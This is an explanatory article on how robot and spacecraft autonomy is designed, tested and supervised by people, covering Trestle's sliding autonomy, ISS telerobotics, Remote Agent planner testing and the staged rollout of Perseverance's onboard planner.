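In the bracing example, the rest of the team could keep working. Once the Roving Eye detected that the operator had secured the node, the Mobile Manipulator brought the beam without waiting for another command. But the robots could follow only the expected actions. If the operator did extra tasks first or took apart earlier work, the team lost coordination.

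### Who may start a handover

*TRESTLE*, a project page from the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, lists three ways for an operator to get control. The team could reserve a task for the operator in advance, the operator could step in, or the system could hand over a task after a failure. The researchers compared four modes to find out how much this flexibility mattered.

| Mode | What the operator does |
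|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Nothing |
| System-initiative sliding autonomy | Helps when the robots ask, but cannot interrupt them |
| Mixed-initiative sliding autonomy | Helps when the robots ask, and can also take over at any time |
| Teleoperation | Controls all the robots throughout |

The system-initiative mode suits an operator who has other work or looks after several teams, but it works only as well as the robots can detect their own failures. In the mixed-initiative mode, an operator can catch a failure that the software has missed, but only while watching the robots.

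### When a robot should ask for help

The software detected physical failures, such as a beam wedged at an angle or a search that ended without finding a bar code. It also counted as a failure any attempt that exceeded a time limit, which was the average duration of past attempts plus an allowance based on how much those durations varied.

A failure did not always lead to a request for help, because another attempt might be quicker. The researchers could have used a fixed rule, such as asking after two failures. Instead, Sellner, Simmons and Singh (2005), in *User Modelling for Principled Sliding Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, developed a way to compare the costs and benefits of asking, using records of how the robots and the operator had performed. In the version used for the square, the software estimated how long the task would take if the robot made the next attempt:

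$$E_{robot} = p\,t_s + (1-p)(t_f + E_{next})$$

Here $p$ is the robot's chance of success, $t_s$ is the time a successful attempt takes and $t_f$ is the time a failed one takes. $E_{next}$ is the expected time to finish after another failure, using the robot or the operator, whichever is then the better choice. The software made the same calculation for the operator and chose whichever had the shorter expected time. It also accounted for how often the current task had already failed, because a robot that has failed once is more likely to fail again.

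Suppose a beam has jammed. The robot has an even chance of docking it on the next attempt, which takes 2 minutes if it works and 4 if it fails. The operator needs 3 minutes and, for simplicity, always succeeds. If the robot tries once more and asks for help only if that fails, the expected time is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (4 + 3) = 4.5 \text{ minutes}$$

Asking immediately takes 3 minutes, so the robot should ask. (These numbers are invented.)

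The software kept separate records for each operator, so it might call a fast operator for help but let the robot try again if a slow one was on duty. Because beginners get faster with practice, the software fitted a logarithmic curve to their past times to predict the next one. An operator's times usually levelled off after about 15 to 20 attempts at a task, and the software then used the operator's average time instead.

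It did not account for whether the operator was busy. Several robots could ask the same person for help at once, and those at the back of the queue then waited idle. Sellner and colleagues proposed adding the time the operator would need to handle earlier requests. In the example, if the operator is busy for another 5 minutes, asking and waiting takes 8 minutes. Trying again during the wait takes 5 minutes on average, because a failed attempt ends before the operator is free.

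### Finding out what went wrong

When a robot asks for help, an operator who has been doing something else must first work out why. The researchers had the system store recent video and replay it with each request. To find out how much video to replay, they tested 32 people, who played a video game between trials and then had to identify which of seven errors had stopped a docking.

People answered fastest after 5 to 10 seconds of video from the Roving Eye, shown beside a simple drawing of the beam and node. They were most accurate with 20 seconds of video and views from extra cameras. The experiment measured only the diagnosis, so it probably understates the value of accuracy. Someone who saves a few seconds but misidentifies the fault may spend minutes on the wrong repair.

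### Giving control back

Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues had already met the opposite problem in a 1999 project with a single robot arm, described in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*. After a person has worked on a task, the robot may not know what has changed. The person might have forgotten to secure a fastener, or put a tool down at a slightly different angle. The robot in this project therefore looked for an object again before using it if the recorded position was old or an operation had just failed. This works well for a tool that has moved, but it may miss a loose fastener, which can look much the same as a tight one.

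Trestle's robots watched the operator's progress, but the software assumed that the operator would finish the assigned task and then return control immediately. In *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, Simmons, Singh and colleagues call this assumption unsafe. The operator might have given up, gone on to the next task, or finished in a way that left the robots unable to continue.

Operators also had trouble declining a task. If the software had calculated that the operator would do better than the robot, it repeated the calculation when the operator tried to hand the task back. It usually got the same answer and returned the task. Sellner and colleagues considered letting operators insist that the robot make the next attempt, or refuse a task entirely. An operator meant to have authority over the robots needs at least one of these options.

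The records could be misleading too. If a robot did nine-tenths of a docking before getting stuck, and an operator finished it in a few seconds, the software recorded a failure for the robot and a very fast success for the operator. After several such cases, it would overestimate how quickly that operator could do the whole docking and ask for help too often.

### What the trials found

The first trials used an easier task. The Crane hung a 3-metre beam from a cable above two stands, and the other robots tracked the swinging beam, grasped it and docked both ends. *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Assembly by Coordinated Teams* (Brookshire, Singh and Simmons, 2004) compares three ways of doing this task: full autonomy, teleoperation and sliding autonomy, in which the operator could step in at any time.

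Sellner and colleagues counted each side of the square as one trial. Two operators each built 12 sides by teleoperation, 16 in the system-initiative mode and 20 in the mixed-initiative mode, in random order. With the 24 fully autonomous attempts, that made 120 trials. The operators sat with their backs to the robots and saw only video from one camera and a drawing based on its measurements. In the system-initiative trials, their screens stayed off and they worked on something else until a sound alerted them. In the mixed-initiative trials, they watched throughout and took over whenever they thought they would be faster.

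| | Full autonomy | Sliding autonomy | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 75% | Generally between the other two, and higher in the mixed-initiative mode | 96% on average |
| Average time per side | About 7.3 minutes | No more than 8.2 minutes | 12.2 to 15.2 minutes, depending on the operator |
| Operator's workload | None | About half that of teleoperation | Highest |

The workload scores came from a standard NASA questionnaire that asks about effort, frustration and several kinds of demand.

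Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, concluded from a study with three robots that sliding autonomy was nearly as fast as full autonomy and nearly as reliable as teleoperation. The trials on the square support the claim about speed well, since even the slowest average time with sliding autonomy was about four minutes shorter than the fastest average with teleoperation.

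The averages leave out failed attempts, which favours the less reliable modes. But if each failed autonomous attempt also took 7.3 minutes and the robots could start again, they would need about 9.7 minutes per completed side, still less than an operator working by hand. Starting again might be harder in orbit, where a failed docking could damage a part or push it out of reach.

The claim about reliability is less secure. The percentages correspond to 18 successes in 24 autonomous attempts and 23 in 24 teleoperated ones. If the two modes were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The trials are even less able to show how close sliding autonomy came to teleoperation, because that difference is smaller. In the system-initiative mode, the robots could not ask for help with failures they had not noticed, and for one operator this mode was no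 more reliable than full autonomy.

Both operators were members of the project. The researchers had hoped to use newcomers, but after 14 hours of training the newcomers still took three times as long as experts. With operators that slow, the software would rarely have requested help, so sliding autonomy would probably have done little better than the robots alone.

In the detailed results, one of the two operators had a much lower workload when only answering requests than when watching constantly. The other found the requests frustrating and reported a high workload. Simmons and colleagues later reported the lower workload as a general finding. Sellner and colleagues suggest that skilled operators suffer more from interruptions because the software keeps choosing them. They recommend the mixed-initiative mode for these operators because it gives them more control over their work.

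Reliability matters more as structures grow. Before the project ended, Simmons and colleagues were preparing to build a grid of nine nodes and 12 beams, with tolerances of 1 to 2 millimetres instead of 5. Even if the robots kept their earlier success rate for each beam, they would complete the grid without a failure only 3 per cent of the time. At the per-beam success rate for teleoperation, the figure would be 61 per cent.

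### One request, three delays

Sellner and colleagues describe no added signal delay in these trials, although they expected operators to be on Earth. To see how much a delay would change, suppose the operator can solve the jammed-beam problem with a single set of instructions, so the robot waits only once for each request.

| Delay before the reply | Ask now | Try once more, then ask if necessary | Quicker on average |
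|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 3 min 2 s | 4 min 31 s | Ask now |
| 40 minutes | 43 min | 24 min 30 s | Try once more |
| One sol | 24 h 43 min | 12 h 24 min 30 s | Try once more |

The two choices are equal at a delay of 3 minutes. Beyond that, the robot should make another attempt before asking.

With a two-second delay, the operator could still steer the arm by moving and waiting, and Trestle's method would work much as it did in the laboratory.

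With a 40-minute delay, the operator would have to send a complete routine, such as backing the beam out, turning it slightly and pushing again with limited force. The software's time limit for operators would also need to be longer. With a 5-minute limit, which might be reasonable in the laboratory, the software would request control back 35 minutes before the operator's first command arrived. By then, the robot might already be doing something else.

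The operator would gain almost nothing by intervening without being asked, because the robots, working at their usual speed, could build all four sides of the square between a camera recording a problem and the operator's command arriving. The mixed-initiative mode would therefore offer little more than the system-initiative one, and the robots would have to detect nearly all their own failures.

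If the reply takes a sol, the robots also need a safe way to wait. The Crane might have to hold the node through a Martian night, while changing temperatures shift the parts and the robots drain their batteries. The robots could wait more safely if they first backed the beam out and secured both pieces, much as a spacecraft enters safe mode before waiting for instructions. While waiting, they could work on another side, but only with the planning layer that Trestle lacked. Before acting on the reply, they would have to measure everything again, because the operator's instructions would describe the scene as it was a sol earlier. A Mars rover that ends its drive because it cannot find a safe path is in a similar position, but it usually has no load to support while it waits.

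The calculation counts only time, a flaw that matters more as delays grow. With a one-sol delay, trying again saves about half a sol on average. If an attempt could break the node and a replacement took 30 sols, a one-in-60 chance of breakage would cancel that saving. Sellner and colleagues suggested including repairs and other costs but left this for future work.

Simmons and colleagues also planned to let the operator advise the robots, for example to use a different node or build the left side first, and then return control without steering an arm. This would suit long delays because the advice takes only one message. Longer video replays also suit long delays, if the radio link can carry them, because saving a few seconds on the diagnosis makes no difference when a reply takes forty minutes.

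### Operators on the space station

Astronauts orbiting Mars could control robots on the surface without the long signal delay between Mars and Earth. ESA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested this idea in a joint experiment called Surface Avatar, in which astronauts on the International Space Station controlled robots in a simulated Martian landscape in Germany. The station usually communicates with the ground through relay satellites about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal's round trip takes roughly half a second.

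The station had already been used for rover tests in 2013. According to *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017), each astronaut fully understood the robot's situation, including what it would do next, more than 67 per cent of the time. A three-dimensional display of the robot's state and activity was an important aid. The tests also suggested that designers should plan for changes in the link's delay, data rate and availability, even when the link is short.

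Surface Avatar used what its developers call scalable autonomy. Albu-Schäffer, Leidner and colleagues explain that the crew could control a robot directly, share control with it, or delegate a whole task and supervise. Astronauts made this choice themselves, whereas Trestle's software could assign a task to the operator. Letting astronauts choose avoids the argument over who should make the next attempt, but relies more on their judgment.

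In July 2023, Frank Rubio commanded three robots and completed all the tasks in a two-hour session, according to DLR (2023). He used a humanoid robot, Rollin' Justin, to unload a lander and install a seismic sensor, and a rover to monitor the terrain. ESA's *Controlling a robot team from space* reports that in the third session, Tracy Dyson and Jeanette Epps operated a team that included a robot dog.

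Jonny Kim took part in the fourth and last session in the summer of 2025. He told Spot, a four-legged robot with a gripper, to find sample containers and take them to a transfer station (DLR, 2025). While Spot worked, Kim turned to Rollin' Justin, which had to carry the containers to the lander. ESA's *Training robots from space* (2025) adds that Kim guided Justin with both direct control and pre-set commands.

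These sessions show that one astronaut can direct several robots and give each a different amount of freedom. Rubio's completed tasks do not show how much the flexible control helped, because an astronaut using only direct control might also have completed them, perhaps more slowly. Trestle's trials, though small, included that comparison. The half-second delay is also near the easy end of the range, so the results apply much better to a crew orbiting Mars than to operators on Earth.

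### Making the structure easier to build

NASA's ARMADAS project, at Ames Research Center, reduces its robots' need for help by having them build with identical open-framed blocks that lock together in a regular lattice. In a laboratory demonstration reported in *Ultralight, strong, and self-reprogrammable mechanical metamaterials* (Gregg, Catanoso and colleagues, 2024), robots assembled 256 of these blocks. Some robots walk over the outside of the lattice to carry and place blocks, while another type moves through the inside and fastens them.

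The robots track their position by counting blocks as they move along the lattice. They don't need a camera to measure it, so they avoid the difficulty Trestle's robots had in judging whether a beam was fully in its node. The regular spacing also makes faults easier to describe to a distant operator, who can identify a block by its place in the lattice. However, the structure has to be made of these blocks, and a robot that meets a bent block or a jammed fastener may still need a person to decide what to do.

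## Testing the software and introducing it in stages

Trestle's researchers could measure how often their robots succeeded by having them build the same square over and over. A planner is harder to test, because it may produce a different plan each time.

Engineers can simulate an entire command sequence before sending it. An onboard planner makes its plan after the last contact with Earth, so nobody can check that plan before the spacecraft starts to carry it out. Engineers instead have to test the planner on a sample of situations and judge from the results how it will behave in others.

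*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) explains that a planner can fail by producing a plan that breaks one of the spacecraft's rules or by running out of time before it finds a plan. Remote Agent's planner had so many possibilities to search that some solvable problems would always take too long, so the testers could only try to show that such problems were rare.

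The testers described each planning problem by 20 inputs, such as the starting time, the condition of the camera and the length of a turn, and picked between two and ten values for each. Those values can be combined in about 30 billion ways, although some combinations could never occur in flight. One round of testing covered 289 cases and took about six working weeks. At that rate, testing every combination would take more than ten million years.

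Faster computers would not have helped much, because running the cases took only about half a day. The testers spent three weeks updating the tests to match changes in the software, and most of the remaining time working out why cases had failed. A program checked each finished plan against a list of requirements that spacecraft engineers had reviewed in plain English. If the list left out a requirement, the program would accept a plan that broke it.

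### Covering every pair of values

The testers needed only 126 cases to cover every possible pair of values at least once. They wrote another 119 that each changed one value in a problem the planner could already solve, which made the cause of a failure easy to find.

Suppose an engine starts quickly or slowly, the next session of asteroid pictures is soon or much later, and the turn to the first asteroid is short or long. These make eight combinations, but four tests can cover every pair of settings. These tests can miss a fault that appears only in one of the four untested combinations.

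| Test | Engine start | Next pictures | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quick | Soon | Long |
| 2 | Quick | Later | Short |
| 3 | Slow | Soon | Short |
| 4 | Slow | Later | Long |

Suppose the planner fails only when the engine starts slowly, the pictures are due soon and the turn is long. Each pair of these conditions occurs in at least one test, but no test combines all three, so the planner passes every test. Remote Agent's planner had a bug that depended on the same three quantities. The pair tests missed it, and the team found it by luck while integrating the software.

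Changing one value at a time exposed 104 bugs, and the pair tests exposed another 25. The team found 64 more during development or in separate tests of the planner's connections to other software. The two main sets of tests caught 88 per cent of the known bugs that led to a plan that broke a rule or to no plan at all, but only half of the known bugs in the planner's connections and its reasoning program. Nobody knows how many bugs remained, and Smith and colleagues write that they had no objective way to measure how much of the planner's behaviour their tests had covered.

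### Many cheap tests and a few realistic ones

The most realistic test equipment was the least available, because the Remote Agent team shared it with the rest of the Deep Space 1 project. It also could not run faster than real time. On one such testbed, the team completed ten tests in four weeks. The team's own simulators could skip idle periods and run a six-day mission in less than an hour. Bernard and colleagues list how the team divided the work.

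| Test equipment | Tests | Software versions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workstations (planner only) | 269 | 6 |
| The team's own spacecraft simulators | More than 300 | 6 |
| A flight processor with the project's simulators | 10 | 1 |
| A flight computer with some spare spacecraft hardware | 10 | 2 |
| The project's main testbed, also with spare hardware | 2 | 1 |

Twenty-two of the more than 3,400 test runs used spare spacecraft hardware. The team tried hundreds of faults on the cheap simulators and kept the realistic equipment for the normal plan and a few safety checks. In one of these checks, engineers had Remote Agent run a script that deliberately used too much memory, processor time and radio capacity.

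The team expected simulator results to hold on the spacecraft because Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with the flight software in both settings. Nayak and colleagues report that simulator testing exposed more than 800 bugs in six months, all of which the team fixed. Bernard and colleagues count only 580 formal problem reports over two years, probably because developers fixed many bugs without filing a report. When the team later ran six of the most likely or most serious fault scenarios on the flight processor, it found no new bugs.

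Six runs are not many, though, and a cheap simulator can reproduce its makers' mistakes. The planner's testers had assumed that turns would take at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. Tests within the assumed range could not have shown how the planner would handle a longer turn. Of the 580 reports, 91 came in the last four months, partly because the team did not seriously begin connecting Remote Agent to the real flight software until December 1998.

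### Twenty-five times when plans changed shape

In March 1999, two months before the flight, new restrictions from the mission team forced the experimenters to replace their six-day run with a two-day one. The shorter run left fewer gaps between activities, so the planner had to undo its choices more often and sometimes kept searching until its time ran out. Most of the 22 changes that the planner's developers requested that year concerned such failures.

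The testers had no time to repeat all their tests for the new run, so they concentrated on whether the planner could recover if a fault interrupted the plan. A new plan might have to start at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days.

Most of those starting times produce nearly the same plan. Suppose the spacecraft needs an hour to take pictures and must finish by 15:00. Plans that start at 13:10 and 13:20 contain the same activities in the same order. After 14:00 the pictures no longer fit, so the plan changes. Testers therefore need cases just before and just after 14:00, but only a few for the much earlier and later times.

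Using their knowledge of the planner's model, the testers found 25 such times by hand and wrote 88 cases at, near and between them. The cases exposed two new bugs. They also indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5 per cent of starting times, which add up to roughly 14 minutes of the two days. The team wrote a procedure for continuing the experiment if that happened. (Bernard and colleagues put the saving in tests at more than four orders of magnitude, but 172,800 divided by 88 is about 2,000.)

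These 88 cases tested the planner where it was most likely to go wrong, so they were more useful than 88 random ones. But choosing them depended on people noticing every important time, and a later change to the model could have moved those times. The testers used the method only after the team had frozen the model.

### Leaving known bugs in place

Throughout 1998, the team looked for bugs to fix. From January 1999, a developer who wanted to fix a bug had to show a board of senior team members exactly which lines of code would change. The board voted on each request and rejected 18 of the 66 it received.

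| Requests, in order | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First 46 | 10 | 22% |
| Next 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Last 10 | 6 | 60% |

The board became stricter because each fix changed software that had already been through several rounds of tests. The team would have had to repeat those tests to find out whether a fix had broken something else, and it was running out of time on the realistic equipment. The alternative was to keep the bug and plan the experiment to avoid triggering it.

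The planner had a 0.5 per cent chance of finding no plan. If a fix had removed that risk but carried a 2 per cent chance of introducing a new fault, a figure invented here for illustration, it would have made trouble four times as likely. The team also had a procedure ready for the old problem and would have had none for the new one. In practice, the board had to guess such figures. The mission team applied the same reasoning during the flight when it refused the patch for the deadlock.

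The board's caution gave no protection against the deadlock, because people can avoid only the bugs they know about. The team had mainly tested the models of the spacecraft, and had tested the reasoning programs in the process. Bernard and colleagues concluded that engineers should check those programs much more thoroughly, with formal methods where possible. Such checks are expensive, but several missions could share the cost if they used the same programs.

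### Testing Perseverance's planner

The engineers who built Perseverance's planner largely avoided one of Remote Agent's two failures. Their planner never undoes a choice. They also showed that each part of the calculation has a limited amount of work, which proves that the planner always finishes. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives a target of less than 30 seconds per schedule and an upper estimate of 60 seconds. Another limit controls how often the planner runs so that other software can use the processor.

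A planner that always finishes can still produce a bad schedule. It might leave out an important activity, start a motor before it is warm enough or let the rover sleep through a relay session. The engineers had to test for those errors, but there were again far too many possible schedules to check one by one.

Earlier teams had tested the planning software on Earth Observing-1 and IPEX mainly by scenario, taking an expected plan and varying its details. Perseverance's testers judged this insufficient for a more complicated vehicle in a less predictable place, so they tested mainly by function. They wrote separate groups of cases for heating, sleep, energy, conditions between activities, the handover from one plan to the next, and the planner's effect on fault protection.

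*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes one test that checked whether a single failure would ruin the rest of a plan. The plan had five activities, A to E. Activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. D could run once C had either finished or dropped out of the schedule, and E depended on D in the same way. An engineer made A fail, and the planner correctly removed C but kept D and E. The people who plan Perseverance's drives needed this behaviour because their activities use the same kind of conditions.

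Failures in such a test are easier to diagnose than failures in a full day's plan because they have fewer possible causes. But functions that work separately can still interfere with each other, so the testers also used whole plans and ran some tests on a full-scale copy of the rover. These system tests showed that plans covering several sols needed more activities than the designers had expected, so the team moved a postponed feature for handling long lists into the first release.

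The campaign included 182 test cases and led to 59 problem reports. Parjan and Gaines write that the team had dealt with 57 anomalies by the end of testing for the first release. Engineers either corrected the software or gave operators a rule about what to avoid, much as Remote Agent's board had done. After a correction, they repeated the test that had failed. They also reran a large part of the earlier tests on the next version of the flight software.

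Remote Agent's team often did not have time for that much retesting. It had a short slot before an asteroid flyby, and there could be no experiment without the software. Perseverance could keep using fixed timetables for as long as the planner needed work, but this delayed the planner's use, which the mission had originally hoped to begin 90 days after landing.

### Real plans instead of random ones

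Because of the delay, the testers also had a record of the same vehicle doing the same work, which Remote Agent's team had lacked. Most of the testing for the first release took place in spring 2022, more than a year after landing. The team converted plans that Perseverance had carried out between sols 100 and 600 into the new format, then ran them through the planner with real data on temperatures, battery charge and how long activities took.

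Reich and Chien report that the team dropped a formal Monte Carlo campaign, which would have tested the planner on many randomly varied plans. They considered it unnecessary once they had real plans, though they say it would have been critical if the planner had been in charge from landing.

Real plans have an important advantage over random ones because they contain combinations of activities that people actually request, under conditions that occur on Mars. Someone who writes a random simulation has to decide how much each quantity may vary and can get it wrong, as Remote Agent's testers did with the length of turns.

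But the record covered only 500 sols, about three-quarters of a Martian year, so it did not include every season. People had also written those plans for fixed start times, with spare time around each activity. Once they had a planner, they would write plans with wider windows and more optional work. Random variation could have tested some of those combinations early. The functional tests covered part of the gap, and the team reduced it further by limiting what the planner could do at first.

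### Half an hour on Mars

The planner took control of Perseverance in several steps. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives the completion date of the second release. The other dates and details come from Waldram and from Reich and Chien.

| Date | Where | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Copy of the rover on Earth | Mainly observations from the mast |
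| November 2022 | Copy of the rover | More kinds of activity, including a self-driven drive |
| May–July 2023 | Mars | About 30 minutes of dummy activities |
| | Mars | Dummy activities with relay sessions, heating, sleep and waking |
| | Mars | A full sol of real science and engineering |
| August 2023 | Copy of the rover | A rehearsal with the operations team |
| October 2023 | Mars | Daily operations, with activities in a fixed order |
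| By May 2024 | Mars | Daily operations, with reordering and optional activities |

The dummy activities in the first trial on Mars did not move any part of the rover. They let the team check that the planner could start an activity early or late, stop one that ran too long and give up control on command. If the planner had failed, the mission would have lost little more than half an hour.

The next trial was riskier because a rover that fails to wake up can miss a relay session. The planner also had to heat equipment while the rover's main computer was asleep. The team still used dummy activities, so a scheduling mistake could not make the rover drive or move its arm at the wrong time. The planner did not run real work until the third trial, after it had managed communication and sleep on Mars.

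All three trials succeeded, which was good evidence that the tests on Earth applied to the real rover. But the trials gave little information about ordinary use, because specialists had written the plans long in advance and inserted them into the usual process, without having to produce a new plan every day from the previous day's results.

### Preparing the people

Perseverance's operators were used to choosing when each activity would start, but with the onboard planner they had to specify when it could start and what it depended on. If they left out a condition, the planner might produce a schedule that followed every instruction but was still wrong.

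From February to May 2023, the planner's developers met weekly with the instrument teams to work out how each instrument would operate under the new system. They told scientists that the energy savings made the change worth the effort. Between April and September, staff practised writing plans in exercises without the rover. One exercise covered the change from the old procedures to the planner and back.

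In July, more than 150 people attended a "flight school" of seven live sessions, with over ten hours of material. It covered planning, commanding, checking the results and dealing with anomalies.

The rehearsal in August tested the people and the software together. Teams wrote a plan on a realistic schedule, ran it on the copy of the rover, and used the results to plan the following sol. Some staff had to come in on days off because the real rover still needed plans. Waldram says that Mars teams at JPL have rarely, if ever, tried such a rehearsal during a mission. The team met all its objectives except one, having only partly tested heating that continued through the handover from one plan to the next.

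The mission also created a temporary job, the onboard planner chair, for an expert who helped colleagues write and check plans and recorded what the planner had actually done on Mars. The job lasted about six months, until other engineers had learned to do its tasks. Training alone would probably not have been enough, since few people can remember every detail of a lecture when an unfamiliar problem comes up months later. If the job had been permanent, the rest of the team might never have learned to manage without an expert.

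### Keeping the order fixed, then letting it change

Waldram compares the first release to an accordion. Activities could get shorter or longer and start earlier or later, but they stayed in the order people had chosen. Even five activities can be put in 120 different orders. The team allowed only one, which made the planner's behaviour much easier to predict while operators were learning to use it.

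The rover saved energy by sleeping when work ended early, but the restriction prevented it from using that energy for extra activities on the same sol. Parjan and Gaines report that in the early period about 20 per cent of the saved energy was wasted because the battery was nearly full.

Once the planner was in service, the team's main aim for it, apart from fixing critical bugs, was to remove these restrictions. Engineers tested the second release's features while the first release was already running the rover. The second release let the planner reorder activities within limits set by people and add optional ones when there was enough time and energy. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the planner had all the desired features by May 2024, about seven months after it entered service.

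### When the team would have gone back

The old procedures remained available as a fallback, but the team did not want to depend on them for particular kinds of work, because people would have had to stay trained in both systems and might have confused them. Before the change, a working group listed everything the mission could do with fixed timetables and looked for an acceptable way to do each with the planner. The new way could be inelegant as long as it worked without unreasonably burdening operators.

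Hazelrig and colleagues also reproduce the team's criteria for abandoning the planner and returning to fixed timetables:

- **Long shifts.** A ten-hour shift would be acceptable on the first day if the causes looked temporary. If several single-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours, the team would reconsider.
- **Too many workarounds.** For each job, the team would multiply the complexity of every workaround by how long people would need it, then add up the results for the whole shift.
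- **Gaps in checking.** A fault in the simulator that checks commands on Earth could leave the team unable to verify part of a plan.
- **Odd heating on Mars.** Almost any strange behaviour in the rover's heating would probably send the team back to the old procedures.

These criteria let the team acknowledge that the change was failing. They were stricter in that respect than Remote Agent's objectives, which did not specify any result that would count as failure. They also covered the operators' workload, since a planner that saved energy on Mars but exhausted its operators would not have been an improvement.

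The criteria were still loose. The workaround score had no limit, and a run of long shifts would lead only to a reassessment. The criteria also didn't require the planner to save a minimum amount of time or energy, so a safe planner that saved neither could have passed.

Shifts later became shorter. Hazelrig and colleagues report that by March 2025, planning a single sol took less than six hours on average. The mission used the old procedures from 8 November to 1 December 2023, when the Sun blocked communication with Mars, and it still needs them for software updates and recovery from safe mode. According to Chien, no anomaly had forced the mission to return to them by September 2025.

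### Twenty-five anomaly reports

Between October 2023 and March 2025, Perseverance's team filed 159 reports of anomalies in operations. Waldram links 25 of them, or 16 per cent, to the new system. The 25 include reports about planning tools and procedures on Earth as well as the software on the rover.

Six of the 25 concerned activities that failed. Waldram attributes three and a half of these to errors in the heating information that people prepare for the planner, one and a half to the planner's software, and one to how people used a ground tool. The counts include halves because some failures had more than one cause. In one case, the planner failed to schedule an activity, partly because of its software. In another, the team activated a plan in an unusual way, which exposed a flaw that made the rover reject the plan file.

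Most of the trouble therefore came from the heating information people gave the planner, not from how it built schedules. Engineers had to produce this information with new scripts that still needed checking by hand, and people made mistakes. The team has since added automatic safeguards to the ground tools.

Waldram says that far more of the reports concerned problems caught on the ground than problems on the rover, but gives no exact number. Reich and Chien count six anomalies found in flight. If these are the rover problems Waldram mentions, as many as 19 of the 25 reports concerned problems caught on the ground. A problem caught there does much less harm, because the team can correct the plan before sending it and does not lose a sol.

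Six failures in more than 250 plans is a low rate for a new system, and none of them made the team stop using the planner. But read literally, the team's own criteria probably required it to return to fixed timetables after problems with heating. The team may have meant that rule only for the first weeks, or it may have seen that these errors made the rover miss an activity but didn't endanger its equipment. Either way, people who had spent years building the system judged how serious its failures were.

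## Planning, checking and reviewing from Earth

Perseverance's operators cannot watch the onboard planner at work, so they predict what the rover is likely to do and check each plan in simulation before it runs. When telemetry arrives, they work out what the rover did and why.

When a spacecraft follows a fixed timetable, operators know what it should do and when, so they can predict its condition accurately. If the telemetry matches the prediction, they can be fairly sure that all went well. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) explains why this test is much weaker when software makes the schedule. A small change in the spacecraft's condition can lead to a very different day's work, even though the software has done what people wanted. The software can also hide a failing part by planning around it.

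Suppose a rover's battery is slowly losing capacity. The planner first leaves out one optional observation, and a few weeks later it leaves out two or three every sol. All the mandatory activities still succeed, so a team that looked only at completed work might not notice a problem. If activities ran at fixed times, the low charge would eventually have interrupted one and drawn attention to the battery. Operators who use a planner have to check the battery itself.

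### Simulating the likeliest day

Perseverance's engineers originally thought they would simulate many possible versions of each plan and change the plan to prevent the bad ones. But the number of versions grows quickly. If ten activities can each finish early, on time or late, there are

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

combinations. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the team now simulates the most likely version, sends the plan and reacts to real problems.

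One simulation is usually enough because most of the combinations lead to similar days. The rover uses most of its cameras in daylight, and it cannot use its mast instruments while it is placing the arm. People also limit when activities may run and which must come first. They never write a plan that could lead to either a drive or a drilling attempt, depending on events. Operators also learn the rule of thumb that an activity starts as early as the plan allows about nine times in ten.

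The team could still miss an unusual combination of delays. It can accept that risk because the rover has other protections and can usually repeat a lost activity on a later sol, whereas a spacecraft flying past a moon may have only one chance.

Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, designed a more thorough process for an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, where a signal takes about four hours each way. Scientists would rank their goals instead of removing the ones that don't fit. Engineers would simulate many outcomes, group the similar ones and closely examine any group that came near a limit. The team would then adjust the goals and simulate again.

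In one of the researchers' scenarios, the spacecraft is mapping Triton when its software detects a plume erupting from the surface. The software interrupts the map to observe the plume, then replans to lose as little of the map as possible. Scientists would have to decide before the flyby how much of the map they were willing to give up. The researchers tried out mock-ups of their tools with JPL operators, but the process is a proposal for future missions.

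### Why an activity is missing

Before sending a plan to Perseverance, engineers run it through two main programs. Copilot arranges the activities using the same core method as the onboard planner. SSim, a simulator based on the rover's flight software, then runs the plan starting from the rover's latest reported condition and reschedules activities along the way.

Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020: Ground Software*, note that SSim cannot reproduce the day exactly because it has to use predicted temperatures, battery charge and activity durations. It may therefore reschedule at different times from the rover. A successful simulation shows that the plan should work if the forecasts are roughly right, but the forecasts don't always agree. In March 2025, Hazelrig and colleagues wrote that the mission was using three power models and had not reconciled them.

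People also check plans against flight rules, which restrict what they may command the rover to do. Shortly before landing, software could check only about 60 of roughly 800 rules, and teams checked most of the others by hand.

If the simulated schedule puts an activity at a bad time, operators can usually see which restriction they forgot. It is harder to tell why an activity is missing. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a program that finds the reason in two steps.

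The planner places activities in order of priority, so an activity may be missing because more important ones left no room for it. Crosscheck repeats the scheduling with only some of the more important ones, halving the range each time, until it finds the point at which the missing activity no longer fits. With 16 activities, this takes about four repeats. Crosscheck then tests the restrictions at that point one by one, then in pairs, then in threes, until it finds a combination that leaves no possible start time.

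Suppose a laser measurement takes an hour and has three restrictions.

| Restriction | Start times it allows |
|---|---|
| Scientists want it to start between 12:00 and 14:00 | 12:00–14:00 |
| Another activity is using the mast until 13:00 | 13:00 or later |
| The laser cannot fire during a relay session from 13:30 to 15:00 | 12:30 or earlier, or 15:00 or later |

Any two of these restrictions can be met together, but no start time meets all three. Crosscheck would list all three and suggest restrictions to relax. The team could free the mast by 12:30 or let the measurement start at 15:00. The team has to choose because Crosscheck cannot determine whether the afternoon light would spoil the measurement.

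### Recovering the planner's reasoning

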